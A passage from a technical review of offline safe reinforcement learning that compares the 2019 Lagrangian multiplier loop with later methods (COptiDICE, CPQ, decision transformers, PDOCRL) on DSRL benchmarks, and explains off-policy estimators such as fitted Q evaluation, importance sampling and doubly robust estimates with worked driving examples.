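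So fixed penalties can work here, but after a grid search the user still has to identify the acceptable policies. Without a simulator, the user must rely on FQE, and some policies will pass only because FQE has underestimated their costs. The loop also depends on FQE, but its policies in this experiment almost always met the limits, so choosing the wrong one would have done less harm.

### One track and one starting point

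Every episode in the racing experiment starts at the same point on the track, and Le and colleagues describe both the environment and the policy they evaluated as deterministic. The policy therefore drives the same lap every time. One run in the simulator measures its costs exactly, but only for that lap. The fixed number of tiles suggests that the track also stayed the same. A network could do well by learning what to do at each place on this track and still fail on a different one.

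It's also unclear how much of the track the recorded data covered well. The conference version of the paper by Le and colleagues gives about 5,000 trajectories, while the longer version with appendices gives about 1,500. Both give about 94,000 transitions, so the average trajectory had about 19 transitions by the first count or 63 by the second. The longest recorded episode had 469 time steps. Since all the trajectories start at the same point, short ones would mostly cover the first stretch of the track. If the average was 19, there could be far less data on the later bends than the total suggests.

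Le and colleagues also used the simulator in a way that would not be possible in a real batch problem. They found that both limits held by running the learned policies, which is direct evidence that the learning worked. This does not show that someone with only the recorded data could have known beforehand that the limits would hold. That would require accurate FQE estimates for the policies the loop returned, and the paper compares estimators on only one selected policy. It also does not explain how B, η and the networks were chosen. If they were chosen using simulator runs, the learning was not entirely offline.

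### Reruns by other groups

Two later papers used the 2019 method as a baseline for their own methods on new problems. *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, da Silva and colleagues, 2022) used a 5 × 5 grid on which an agent earns the most reward by walking around the outer edge but incurs a cost in the leftmost and rightmost columns, so the reward and the constraint really do conflict. The data were 1,000 trajectories of up to 250 steps from a policy that moved entirely at random.

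They tried five limits on the average cost per step, from 0.4 to 0.8, with 100 trials at each. The 2019 method met all five, but its average reward was 0.82 per step, against 0.90 for their own method. Its costs also varied more between trials. Their spread (twice the standard error) averaged 0.038, against 0.018 for the newer method, although the 2019 method had the smaller spread at a limit of 0.6.

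Their second problem was a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit. They recorded ten separate datasets from a policy trained only to maximise reward. The robot's actions are continuous, so they replaced the 2019 method's FQI with a different offline learner, which makes this a test of the loop more than of the original algorithm. Both methods reached a similar reward, but the 2019 method's cost was 10.4 per cent higher.

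Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got much worse results when they extended the 2019 method to continuous actions. It diverged on all three of the simulated walking and running robots they tested. They attribute this to large errors in the estimated values of actions outside the data. The tests limited the total torque on the joints, with a threshold of 30. Each dataset had two million samples, half from a policy that met the limit and half from one that earned more but exceeded it.

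This explanation is plausible. A randomised driver with 12 actions can try every action in many situations, but a record of continuous torques can cover only a tiny part of what the robot could do, so the learner can underestimate the costs of many more actions. Xu and colleagues add that the 2019 method assumes the behaviour policy explores enough, which is often untrue for real records.

Still, researchers proposing competing methods made these adaptations, and a more carefully tuned version might not have diverged. Neither paper repeated the frozen lake or the racing car. In the reruns, the original method met its limits on the small grid, as it had on the frozen lake, but the adapted versions did less well on the robots with continuous actions. One matched its rival's reward with a higher constraint cost, and the other diverged.

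### Offline driving in later work

Recent offline studies often use MetaDrive, a driving simulator with other traffic. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes experiments on nine MetaDrive tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. Collisions and leaving the road incur costs, and the cost limit is 10 on every task. Each result is an average over three random seeds with 20 test episodes each, which is a broader test than one lap of one track. But a single limit covers both collisions and road departures, so a policy could stay within it by offsetting more of one with fewer of the other, whereas the 2019 experiment had separate limits for braking and lane distance.

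Progress and safety still conflict on these tasks. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares six methods by their average scores across MetaDrive. The method with the highest reward, 0.74, also had the highest cost, 1.24. The one with the lowest cost, 0.07, had a slightly negative reward, so it kept its cost low mainly by failing at the task. If the cost limit is 1, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, five of the six methods met it on average. However, one of those five had an average cost of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it may well have exceeded the limit on some tasks.

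*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats lane keeping as a constrained problem and learns the weights on the different objectives along with the policy, so that nobody has to tune them for each scenario. It reports better efficiency and reliability than ordinary reinforcement learning, as well as real-world demonstrations. This supports using learned multipliers for lane keeping, but not the claim that a fixed record is enough to learn from.

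Other traffic makes coverage harder to judge. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) learn from recorded driving in nuPlan, a benchmark for planning in traffic. They point out that a manoeuvre can be common in the record but unsupported in a particular situation. For example, the record may contain many lane changes but none made while another car was overtaking, a gap that a check on the driver's own actions would miss.

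Their method therefore penalises manoeuvres that fit poorly with what the surrounding vehicles did in the record. It scored 86.3 on randomly chosen scenarios in simulated traffic that responds to the car. The same network scored 83.0 when trained with offline learning but without the penalty, and 82.7 when trained only to copy the recorded drivers. The standard deviations across training checkpoints were between 0.5 and 1.2, so the gain is probably real.

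However, the penalty limits departures from the data, not braking or distance from the lane centre. Its weight is also fixed, and choosing it again depended on a simulator. Selim and colleagues compared driving scores on two of the test sets they report, so the reported scores may be somewhat optimistic.

They also drove a full-size autonomous truck with the learned policy on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed and interacted with other vehicles, including one that overtook it, and drove curved sections alone. They describe the results as qualitative evidence that the policy can run on a real vehicle. To show that the truck stayed within a limit on braking or lane distance, they would have had to measure those quantities over many drives.

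## Replacing the learner: methods since 2019

Xu and colleagues attributed the 2019 method's divergence on robots with continuous actions to poor value estimates for actions outside the data. The racing car, with its 12 actions, has a milder risk of the same problem. When FQI picks the next action with the lowest estimated cost, it gives an estimate based on no recorded steps the same weight as one based on 400.

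The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose all 12 actions are equally good in every state, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate is then 1.6 below the true cost on average. If every pass introduces new errors of this size, the shortfalls accumulate, and with γ = 0.95 the Q function settles about 31 below its true value.

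Multipliers can make this problem worse. With a multiplier of 3 on braking, underestimating a braking cost by 1 lowers the estimated combined cost by 3. If the policy exceeds the braking limit, the loop raises the multiplier, and FQI then even more strongly favours actions with low estimated braking costs, including those whose costs are underestimated. FQE learns from the same record and may repeat the error. If it does, the policy appears to meet the limit and the loop lowers the multiplier again.

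In *COptiDICE*'s experiments on small random decision problems, one baseline exploited such errors. It fitted a model to the recorded data and solved that model exactly. When there was little data, the resulting policies severely exceeded the cost limit without earning more reward than the policy that collected the data.

### Adding pessimism to the loop

A pessimistic learner assumes that a cost is high until the data show that it is low. If the states are few enough to count, it can add a surcharge to the FQI target that shrinks with the number N(x, a) of recorded steps:

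y = c + λᵀg + κ/√N(x, a) + γ min over a′ of Q(x′, a′)

Suppose κ = 2, and the record has 400 steps of braking into the hairpin but only 4 of coasting. The penalties are then 0.1 for braking and 1 for coasting. If the estimated costs are 10.5 for braking and 10.0 for coasting, plain FQI chooses coasting. The pessimistic learner adds the penalties, which raises the costs to 10.6 and 11.0, so it chooses braking.

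Counting does not work for camera images, because hardly any state occurs twice. Practical methods instead penalise disagreement between several networks, raise the estimated costs of unrecorded actions, or restrict the policy to actions that resemble recorded ones.

The multiplier loop accepts any batch learner, so a user can replace FQI with a pessimistic one. But the loop also needs pessimistic estimates of the constraint costs, which a single surcharge on the combined cost does not provide. Each constraint therefore needs its own surcharge bᵢ(x, a), which FQE must also include. If the surcharges are fixed functions of state and action, the loop solves another constrained problem, with gᵢ + bᵢ in place of gᵢ, and its convergence proof still applies. The surcharges do tighten the limits on true cost. With γ = 0.95, a surcharge of 0.3 on every step adds 6 to each policy's estimated braking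 cost, so under a limit of 10 the true cost can be at most 4.

The constraint estimates need this extra care because, as *COptiDICE* notes, errors that leave the ranking of actions unchanged can still let a policy pass a threshold. Keeping the policy close to the data, a common form of pessimism, does not solve this problem. In the random decision problems, it helped when the data-collection policy was within the limit, but when that policy exceeded the limit, the methods that stayed close to it severely exceeded the limit too.

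### Reweighting the record: COptiDICE

COptiDICE replaces the loop's repeated learning runs with one optimisation over occupancies. It starts from the linear program for a known model and adds a penalty for departing from the record's occupancy d^D:

minimise Σ d(x, a) c(x, a) + α D_f(d‖d^D)

subject to Σ d(x, a) gᵢ(x, a) ≤ (1 − γ)τᵢ and the usual bookkeeping equations,

where D_f measures how different the two occupancies are and α sets the strength of the penalty. The unknown is the ratio w = d/d^D, a weight for each recorded step. A step with weight 2 should be twice as common under the new policy as in the record.

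With V(x) as the estimated combined cost from state x, the saving from a step is

e(x, a) = V(x) − (c + λᵀg + γ E[V(x′)])

For one simple choice of D_f, the best weight is w = max(0, 1 + e/α). If V(x) is 12 and α = 2, an action that leads to a combined cost of 11 gets a weight of 1.5, and one that leads to 14 gets 0. Substituting this formula leaves a single convex minimisation over V and λ. A multiplier rises when the weighted average of its constraint cost exceeds the limit.

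In practice the expectation over x′ is unknown, so the algorithm uses the one recorded next state instead. This makes no difference if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, steps that turned out well by luck get too much weight.

To guard against errors in the constraint costs, COptiDICE changes the probabilities of the recorded steps to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping them within a distance ε of the originals and satisfying the bookkeeping equations. It then adjusts the multiplier using this higher estimate. Suppose all weights are 1 and a tenth of the steps incur a cost of 1. Ignoring the bookkeeping equations, ε = 0.01 would raise the estimate from 10 to about 14.5 per cent. Because the user sets ε by hand, the higher estimate provides a safety margin for training but is not a confidence bound.

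This margin made the method more robust in simulated control tasks, whether 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the episodes in the dataset met the limit. Without it, the method often exceeded the limit even on the 80 per cent data, and did so severely on the 20 per cent data.

The optimisation returns weights. To get a policy from them, COptiDICE trains a network to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove that this can fail even with good weights. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which imitation from a finite record returns the worse policy with a fixed positive probability.

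### Screening actions: constraints-penalised Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' own method, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), has no multiplier. It learns one Q function for rewards and one for constraint costs, and it raises the cost estimates for actions unlike those in the data. The reward target then includes the next action's value only if that action's estimated constraint cost is within the limit:

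y = r + γ × 1[Q_g(x′, a′) ≤ τ] × Q_r(x′, a′)

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An action can fail the condition because its cost is too high or because the recorded data contain too few similar actions. The zero works as a penalty only if values are positive. If the main objective is a cost written as a negative reward, zero is the best possible value, so the user first has to shift the rewards.

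The screen also leaves out costs already incurred. Suppose the first half of a lap costs 8 whatever the car does, and the second half costs 9 or 1 depending on how the car is driven. With a limit of 10 and no discounting, the second half that costs 9 passes the screen, although the total would be 17. Every action at the start then fails the screen, but the learner gets no signal to drive the second half differently.

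### Sequence models with a cost budget

The Constrained Decision Transformer treats control as prediction. For every recorded step, it computes the reward and the cost that followed until the end of the episode. It then trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from the state, these two totals and the recent history. In Bai and colleagues' notation, the loss is

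−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, R̄ₜ, C̄ₜ, history)

At deployment, the user supplies a desired reward and a cost budget, and the model generates actions that fit them. One training run therefore works for many budgets. The method also does not learn Q functions, so errors cannot build up from one pass to the next as they do in FQI.

However, the model matches its targets and does not optimise anything. With unlimited data, it chooses each action with the probability

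π(a | s, target) = π_β(a | s) × P(target | s, a) / P(target | s),

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the old driver coasted over an icy bridge on 80 per cent of laps and slowed down on the rest. Slowing down always costs 0, while coasting costs 0 or 20 with equal probability. If the user requests a cost of 0, the model coasts with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), or two thirds, and its expected cost is 6.7. Lucky laps look the same as careful ones in the record.

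The data must also contain the requested combination. Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the requested and achieved totals, and their bound grows with 1/α, where α is the probability that the behaviour policy produces that combination. If 500 of 1,000 episodes were fast and 500 were smooth, but only two were both, α is about 0.002 and 1/α is about 500.

A stricter cost target may not help. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested the Constrained Decision Transformer on eight navigation tasks in which a simulated robot must reach goals or press buttons. The model exceeded the cost budget on all eight, even when they set its target as low as a fifth of the budget. The same model kept within the budget after training on data they had selected for safety, so the mix of episodes in the recorded data was a large part of the problem.

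Two recent methods add the missing preference for low cost. Bai and colleagues add a cost penalty to the training loss and adjust its weight according to the current cost estimate, much as the multiplier loop does. They also give more weight to episodes with a good balance of reward and cost. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on learned Q functions for reward and cost. Its analysis covers nearly deterministic problems, where luck, as in the icy bridge example, has little effect on the outcome. Both methods reintroduce value estimates and some of the errors that sequence models were supposed to avoid.

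### Feasible states and hard limits

Methods for limits that must hold at every step first separate feasible states, where a violation is still avoidable, from infeasible ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* then trains the policy differently in each group. Its method, FOCAL, compares a generated action â with the recorded action a and minimises

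- in feasible states, ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â), where Q_r estimates future reward;
- in infeasible states, ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â), where Q_h estimates the worst future violation.

The first term keeps the action close to the data in both cases. The step sizes are λ_r and λ_h. Each recorded step uses only one of the two estimates, so no weight is needed to balance reward against safety. FOCAL leaves out recorded steps with an unsafe action in a feasible state.

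A state's feasibility depends on the lowest hazard value over the available actions, but taking a plain minimum would again favour unrecorded actions with wrong estimates. FOCAL instead uses only recorded actions and fits a value near their minimum, with a regression that penalises overestimates more than underestimates. The relative weight of these errors can change which states count as feasible. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions with hazard values of −1 and 5. If overestimates weigh nine times as much as underestimates, the fitted value is −0.4 and the state counts as feasible. If they weigh four times as much, the value is 0.2 and the state counts as infeasible.

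Wang and Zhang train a series of yes-or-no classifiers instead of fitting such values. A recorded step is a positive example for the next classifier if it involves no violation and leads to a state that the previous classifier accepted. A state wrongly excluded in one round would stay excluded and could lead later rounds to exclude others, so the method protects states from which the record shows a long enough safe continuation. At deployment, a separate pair of networks checks each proposed action, and the method substitutes another action if the check fails.

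These methods need examples of violations or of states close to them. If the recorded data has few, Xue and colleagues generate them with several learned models of the environment. For each state and action, their update uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts. This pessimistic update works only if at least one of the models is about right.

A single hazard function can cover any number of state-wise limits. If h₁ is positive when the car leaves the road and h₂ is positive when it hits something, the larger of the two is at most zero exactly when both limits hold. Limits on totals do not combine this way, because a limit on the sum of the braking and lane totals would let a policy exceed one limit by staying further below the other.

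### Reachability with a moving budget

*Beyond Hard Constraints*, from March 2026, extends reachability to limits on a total. It first learns Q*_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. This function depends on neither the reward nor the policy being learned. If δ is the remaining budget, the allowed actions are those with

Q*_C(s, a) ≤ δ

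An ordinary offline learner then maximises reward over the allowed actions, so it needs no multiplier. In the lap where CPQ's screen failed, the remaining budget after the first half would be 2, which rules out the second half that costs 9.

Subtracting costs from the budget as they occur is enough in a deterministic environment. With randomness it can fail. Suppose the budget is 5, and an action that costs nothing now leads with equal probability to a state from which the lowest possible cost is 0 or one from which it is 10. The expected cost is 5, so the action is allowed. But in the worse state the remaining budget is still 5, and no action fits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* therefore tracks a different quantity in random environments. One rule that would work is

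δ′ = V*_C(s′) + (δ − Q*_C(s, a))/γ,

where V*_C(s′) is the lowest achievable cost from the next state. In the example, the budget becomes 0 in the good state and 10 in the bad one. Some allowed action always remains, and the expected total stays within the original budget if the cost function is accurate.

Ruling out actions in this way can be stricter than the multiplier loop. In the earlier example, with braking costs of 8 and 2 and a limit of 5, it excludes the fast driver and leaves the careful one, whose main cost is 20. The loop's even mixture of the two has a main cost of 15. But ruling out actions ensures that nobody gets a driver whose expected braking cost is above the limit.

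### Guarantees under partial coverage

The 2019 loop has to estimate the constraint costs of every policy it tries, so its theory requires data that cover all of them. Ko and colleagues point out that a pessimistic learner does not remove this requirement. Some intermediate policies may fall outside what the data cover, and their estimated constraint costs then move the multipliers in the wrong direction.

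Their algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids separate evaluations. In the cost notation used here, it works on

L = (1 − γ)Q(x₀, π) + average of w(x, a)[c + λᵀg + γQ(x′, π) − Q(x, a)] − (1 − γ)λᵀτ,

where the average runs over the record. The algorithm adjusts w and π to lower L, and Q and λ to raise it. If w is the correct occupancy ratio for π, the terms with Q cancel on average, and L is (1 − γ) times the Lagrangian of the original loop. If w is wrong for π, some Q can raise L, which discourages that pair. The weights have an upper bound C*, so the search favours policies that the record covers.

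| Method | Driving the record must cover | What the models must represent |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 loop | Every policy the loop may try | The result of a Bellman update on any function in the class |
| *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* | One optimal policy | Costs and transitions, both linear in known features |
| Ko and colleagues | One optimal policy | That policy's occupancy ratio, and the Q functions of all policies in the class |

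Both newer methods weaken the coverage assumption, but they need a known upper bound C* on the optimal policy's occupancy ratio. The linear method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, while an earlier efficient algorithm for linear problems without constraints needed 1/ε⁴. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. But the method assumes that transitions are exactly linear in features that can be specified, which is true of few real systems.

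Ko and colleagues replace linearity with general function classes and drop Bellman completeness. They do need a class that contains the Q functions of all candidate policies. They show that a class with only the optimal ones can leave the algorithm at a false solution, where neither side can improve L but the policy is not optimal. Under their assumptions, the error in the main objective and in each constraint is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

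C* √(log(number of constraints × size of the classes / δ) / n),

where 1 − δ is the probability that the guarantee holds. Extra constraints are cheap in this bound, while poor coverage is expensive: going from C* = 5 to C* = 50 requires about 100 times as many samples. The guarantee also lets the policy exceed each limit by up to this error.

### Results on the DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a set of shared datasets, because ordinary offline benchmarks have no safety constraints. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) counts 38 datasets from three simulators. SafetyGymnasium supplies 16 navigation tasks and 5 with speed limits, and MetaDrive supplies 9 driving tasks. The other 8 are from BulletSafetyGym, which has shorter episodes and simulates balls, cars, drones and four-legged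 "ants", according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual test. Each method is trained with three cost limits and three random seeds. The limits are 10, 20 and 40 for MetaDrive and BulletSafetyGym, and 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium. Each policy's cost is divided by its limit, and a method counts as safe on a task if the average of these normalised costs is below 1.

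Ko and colleagues report these averages over the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks:

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all episodes | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Imitating only episodes within the limit | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR with a multiplier | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.68 | 1.04 |
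| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Only PDOCRL and the simple filter had an average cost below the limit, and the filter earned more reward. PDOCRL was safe on all eight tasks, but on three of them its reward was close to zero or negative. On one task its average cost was 0.86 with a spread of 0.82, so many individual runs probably exceeded the limit.

COptiDICE exceeded the limit by a wide margin even though it uses an upper estimate of cost. This may be partly because it has to extract a policy from learned weights. When Ko and colleagues changed their own method to extract its policy this way, its average reward fell to −0.22 and its cost rose to 1.96.

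BCQ and BEAR are offline learners that keep the policy close to the data, so the two versions with a multiplier resemble a multiplier loop with a pessimistic learner. Their high costs are consistent with the finding from the random decision problems that staying close to the data does not enforce a limit. But these versions adjust the multiplier while the policy is still learning, whereas the 2019 loop computes a full best response before each adjustment and returns a mixture. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how a full loop with a surcharge on each constraint would perform.

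The filter is also hard to beat on SafetyGymnasium. Haroon and Fleming used 15 tasks with budgets of 20 or 25, and imitating only the episodes within budget was safe on 12. The filter works because the recorded data contain plenty of acceptable behaviour. Ko and colleagues explain that the BulletSafetyGym data came from expert policies trained under a range of cost limits. If every recorded driver broke the limit, as the original problem statement allows, the filter would leave no episodes to imitate.

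Papers from 2026 report better results, though these are the developers' own comparisons and the sets of tasks differ. Wang and Zhang's method was safe on all 17 tasks from BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, but these exclude the eight navigation tasks on which the Constrained Decision Transformer failed. FOCAL was safe on every DSRL task in its evaluation. Hu and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed strong baselines across all 38 tasks. As in the racing experiment, the costs were all measured by running the finished policies in a simulator, which a user with only the recorded data cannot do.

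### How many constraints?

Each DSRL task has one cost and one limit, so the 38 tasks cannot test whether a method satisfies several limits at once. The formulations of COptiDICE and the two primal-dual methods allow any number of constraints, but COptiDICE's own experiments and Ko and colleagues' benchmark runs use only one. Bai and colleagues' sequence models, FOCAL, and Wang and Zhang's method each start from a single cost. Ni and colleagues' *CORMA* is an exception among the sequence models because it has one budget per constraint.

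*Beyond Hard Constraints* presents its method for one cost and extends it to several by replacing the budget with a vector. With several costs, each limit may be achievable separately even when no policy meets them all. In the earlier example, the two drivers had braking and lane costs of (5, 30) and (15, 10), and the limits were 8 and 15. The lowest achievable braking cost, 5, and the lowest lane cost, 10, would each pass a separate check, but neither driver nor any mixture of the two meets both limits.

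For a sequence model, each extra budget makes the requested combination of targets rarer in the recorded data. If a tenth of the episodes meet each of two independent targets, only a hundredth meet both. Adding a second limit to COptiDICE is a small change to the algorithm, requiring another multiplier and another upper estimate, but how well it works can't be inferred from DSRL.

### When to keep the loop

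The multiplier loop remains attractive when there are several limits. Adding a limit requires another cost function, evaluation and multiplier, but the learner stays the same. The user can also switch to a better learner as methods improve. The loop was at least tested with two conflicting limits, on the racing car.

The loop's main drawback is the number of learning runs it needs. The small two-driver example took 21 rounds of two runs each, whereas COptiDICE, CPQ and PDOCRL learn everything in a single run. Sequence models and *Beyond Hard Constraints* can also change the budget without retraining. The newer methods handle unrecorded actions more carefully, which matters most with continuous actions, where the adapted versions of the loop did worst.

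For a record with a dozen discrete actions, good coverage and several limits, the loop with a pessimistic learner and a surcharge on each constraint is a reasonable choice. For continuous actions and a single limit, one of the newer methods is probably better. In either case, if the record contains enough episodes that stay within the limits, imitating those episodes is worth trying first, because many methods that are more complicated did worse on DSRL.

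## Other estimators, and how they compare

Fitted Q evaluation is one of several ways to estimate a policy's constraint cost from another driver's record. The alternatives require different things from the record and fail in different ways. Their errors have two parts, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the estimates from many independent records of the same size, and variance measures how much the estimates differ between records.

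### Bias and variance on a single bend

Suppose a car runs 3 metres off centre when it enters a bend fast and 1 metre when it enters slowly. The old driver entered 10 per cent of bends fast, so about ten of the 100 bends in the record are fast. The new driver will enter half of all bends fast and will therefore average 2 metres off centre, which is over the limit of 1.5 metres.

A regression that ignores entry speed predicts the average recorded cost, 1.2 metres. Importance sampling weights each recorded bend by a ratio ρ, the new driver's probability of the recorded action divided by the old driver's. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a fast entry and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a slow one. The average of the weighted costs is 2 metres if ten bends were fast, but 1.28 metres if five were. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of bends, and gives 1.64 metres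 when five were fast.

A doubly robust estimate combines a model with the weights. It starts from the model's prediction for the new driver and adds the average of ρ × (g − the model's prediction for the recorded action). The table assumes the models were fitted beforehand on other data.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of passing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that ignores speed | 1.20 | 0.06 | Nearly 100% |
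| Importance sampling | 2.00 | 0.43 | 12% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.98 | 0.17 | 0.8% |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 1.2 m for every bend | 2.00 | 0.27 | 2.4% |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 2.8 m (fast) and 1 m (slow) | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0% |

The regression has a small variance but a large bias, so with more bends its estimates would cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Importance sampling has no bias, but its variance is so large that a failing policy would pass on 12 per cent of records. Dividing by the sum of the importance weights adds a little bias and removes most of the variance.

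### Importance sampling over a whole drive

Over an episode the ratios multiply. Let ρ_t = π(a_t | x_t)/π_β(a_t | x_t), where π_β is the behaviour policy, and let ρ_{0:t} be the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. With N recorded episodes of T steps, the two basic estimates are

Ĝ = (1/N) Σ ρ_{0:T−1} Σ_t γᵗ g_t  (whole-trajectory)

Ĝ = (1/N) Σ Σ_t γᵗ ρ_{0:t} g_t  (per-decision)

where the outer sums run over episodes. The per-decision version weights the cost at step t only by the actions up to that step, because later actions can't affect it. Both have weighted versions, which replace N with the sum of the weights.

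These estimates need complete episodes in order, and the probability that the old driver chose each action. The old driver must also have had some chance of taking every action the new driver would take. The estimates don't need a model of the car or a value function. If the log lacks the probabilities, the analyst must estimate them. Voloshin and colleagues warn that this goes wrong when human drivers act on something the log leaves out. For example, a driver who braked for a pedestrian will seem to have braked at random if the log doesn't record pedestrians.

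Long episodes cause most of the trouble. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of episodes is N divided by the average squared weight. In the bend example, the average squared weight is 2.78 for one bend, so for ten independent bends it is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000. About 27,000 recorded laps would therefore give as much information as one lap by the new driver.

Milder differences between policies also compound over many steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of home visits to families, with horizons from 4 to 64 steps. In the middle of its five states, the old policy visits with probability 0.4 and the new one with probability 0.1, so the squared ratio of their action probabilities averages 1.375 per step under the old policy. If every family stayed in that state, 500 recorded episodes would have an effective sample size of about 140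 after 4 steps and less than one after 20.

A deterministic target policy is harder still to evaluate, because the ratio is 0 at any step where its action differs from the recorded one. If the two agreed on 95 per cent of steps, the probability of their agreeing on all 469 steps of the longest racing episode would be about 4 in 100 billion.

Le and colleagues report that per-decision importance sampling typically returned 0 on the racing car. This method requires the recorded actions to match the policy's only up to the step where a cost occurs. At 95 per cent agreement, some episodes would match for dozens of steps, so a result of 0 suggests that the agreement was much lower. At 50 per cent, even the best match among a few thousand episodes would last only about a dozen steps. If the car doesn't brake in those steps, its estimated braking cost is exactly 0.

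With positive rewards, an estimate of 0 would make a good policy look worthless, and nobody would deploy it. For a constraint cost, 0 is the best possible result, so the policy passes any limit. The weighted version fails visibly because it divides 0 by 0. For the unweighted versions, one can simply check the average weight, which should be close to 1. If it is near 0, the record has hardly any driving like the new driver's.

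Le and colleagues also tried replacing the target policy with a randomized one that gave every action some probability. The errors remained large, and even an accurate estimate would have been for a slightly different policy.

Could a cleverer formula avoid this? Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no unbiased one can in the hardest case, where every history of observations counts as its own state and costs arrive only at the end. There the variance of any unbiased estimate from one episode is at least

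Σ_t E[ ρ_{0:t−1}² × Var(V(x_t)) ],

where V is the target policy's value function and the variance is over the next observation, given the history. The squared products can make this bound grow exponentially with the horizon. Avoiding that takes stronger assumptions, such as the Markov assumption, which FQE makes. If it is false, FQE's estimate is biased.

### Models of the environment

A model-based estimate fits the transition probabilities and the per-step costs to the record, and then simulates the target policy M times:

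Ĝ = (1/M) Σ Σ_t γᵗ ĝ(x̂_t, â_t),

where the hats mark simulated states and actions and fitted costs. This needs only the recorded tuples and some starting states. Once someone has fitted the model, it can evaluate any number of policies, and every constraint together, which suits a multiplier loop that produces hundreds of policies. FQE has to start again for each policy.

A model-based estimate is typically biased, and the bias grows along the simulated drive. If the model moves the car 2 centimetres too close to the centre at each step, the car is a metre out of place after 50 steps, and the lane cost comes out too low. Voloshin and colleagues add that fitting the next state is often more prone to small errors than fitting Q directly. With a table of states, FQE and the model converge to the same answer wherever the record has data, because both use the same observed frequencies.

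Jiang and Li's more basic objection to regression, which also applies to FQE, is that the size of the bias is unknown, because nobody can generally tell from the data how far a function class is from the truth. They argue that every assumption made in evaluation makes the result less credible. This is a good reason to prefer importance sampling for short episodes, but for a 469-step drive its estimate is unbiased yet almost always 0, so it isn't credible either.

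### Doubly robust estimates

The doubly robust estimate for a whole episode corrects a fitted Q̂ at every recorded step:

Ĝ = (1/N) Σ { V̂(x₀) + Σ_t γᵗ ρ_{0:t} [ g_t + γV̂(x_{t+1}) − Q̂(x_t, a_t) ] }

Q̂ can come from FQE or from a model, and V̂(x) is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions in state x. The term in square brackets is the error of Q̂ on one recorded step. If Q̂ is 0 everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

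The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the action probabilities or Q̂ is correct. With known probabilities, it is unbiased for any Q̂ if the evaluation data wasn't used to fit Q̂ or learn the target policy. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the record in two, fit Q̂ on each half, apply the formula to the other half and average the results. The multiplier loop doesn't meet the condition for unbiasedness because it learns and evaluates on the same record.

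Jiang and Li show that a good Q̂ removes only the variance due to the old driver's random choice of actions. Squared ratios still multiply the variance from the car's random movements and from random costs, so long episodes remain a problem.

Their experiments fit this analysis. On Mountain Car, a deterministic task of 100 steps, the doubly robust estimate with the best data split beat both kinds of importance sampling at all four levels of similarity between the policies. On a sailing task with random outcomes, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimate at two of the four levels.

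The weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimate divides the ratios by their average at each step. Another variant, MAGIC, applies the corrections for the first few steps of an episode and uses Q̂ for the rest. It combines the estimates from several switching points to minimise the estimated squared bias plus variance.

### Ratios of occupancies

Distribution-ratio methods replace the product of many ratios with the single ratio of occupancies that COptiDICE also uses, w(x, a) = d^π(x, a)/d^D(x, a):

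Ĝ = 1/(1 − γ) × average over the record of w(x, a) g(x, a)

In the two-state lane example with γ = 0.9, a new policy that starts at the centre spends 14 per cent of its discounted time at the edge. If 5 per cent of the recorded steps are at the edge, each of them gets a weight of 2.8, and the estimate is 10 × 0.05 × 2.8 = 1.4, which is correct. The weight doesn't depend on how many steps came before, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon.

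The hard part is finding w. The right w satisfies an equation for every function f:

average of w(x, a) [ f(x, a) − γ f(x′, π(x′)) ] = (1 − γ) × average of f(x₀, π(x₀))

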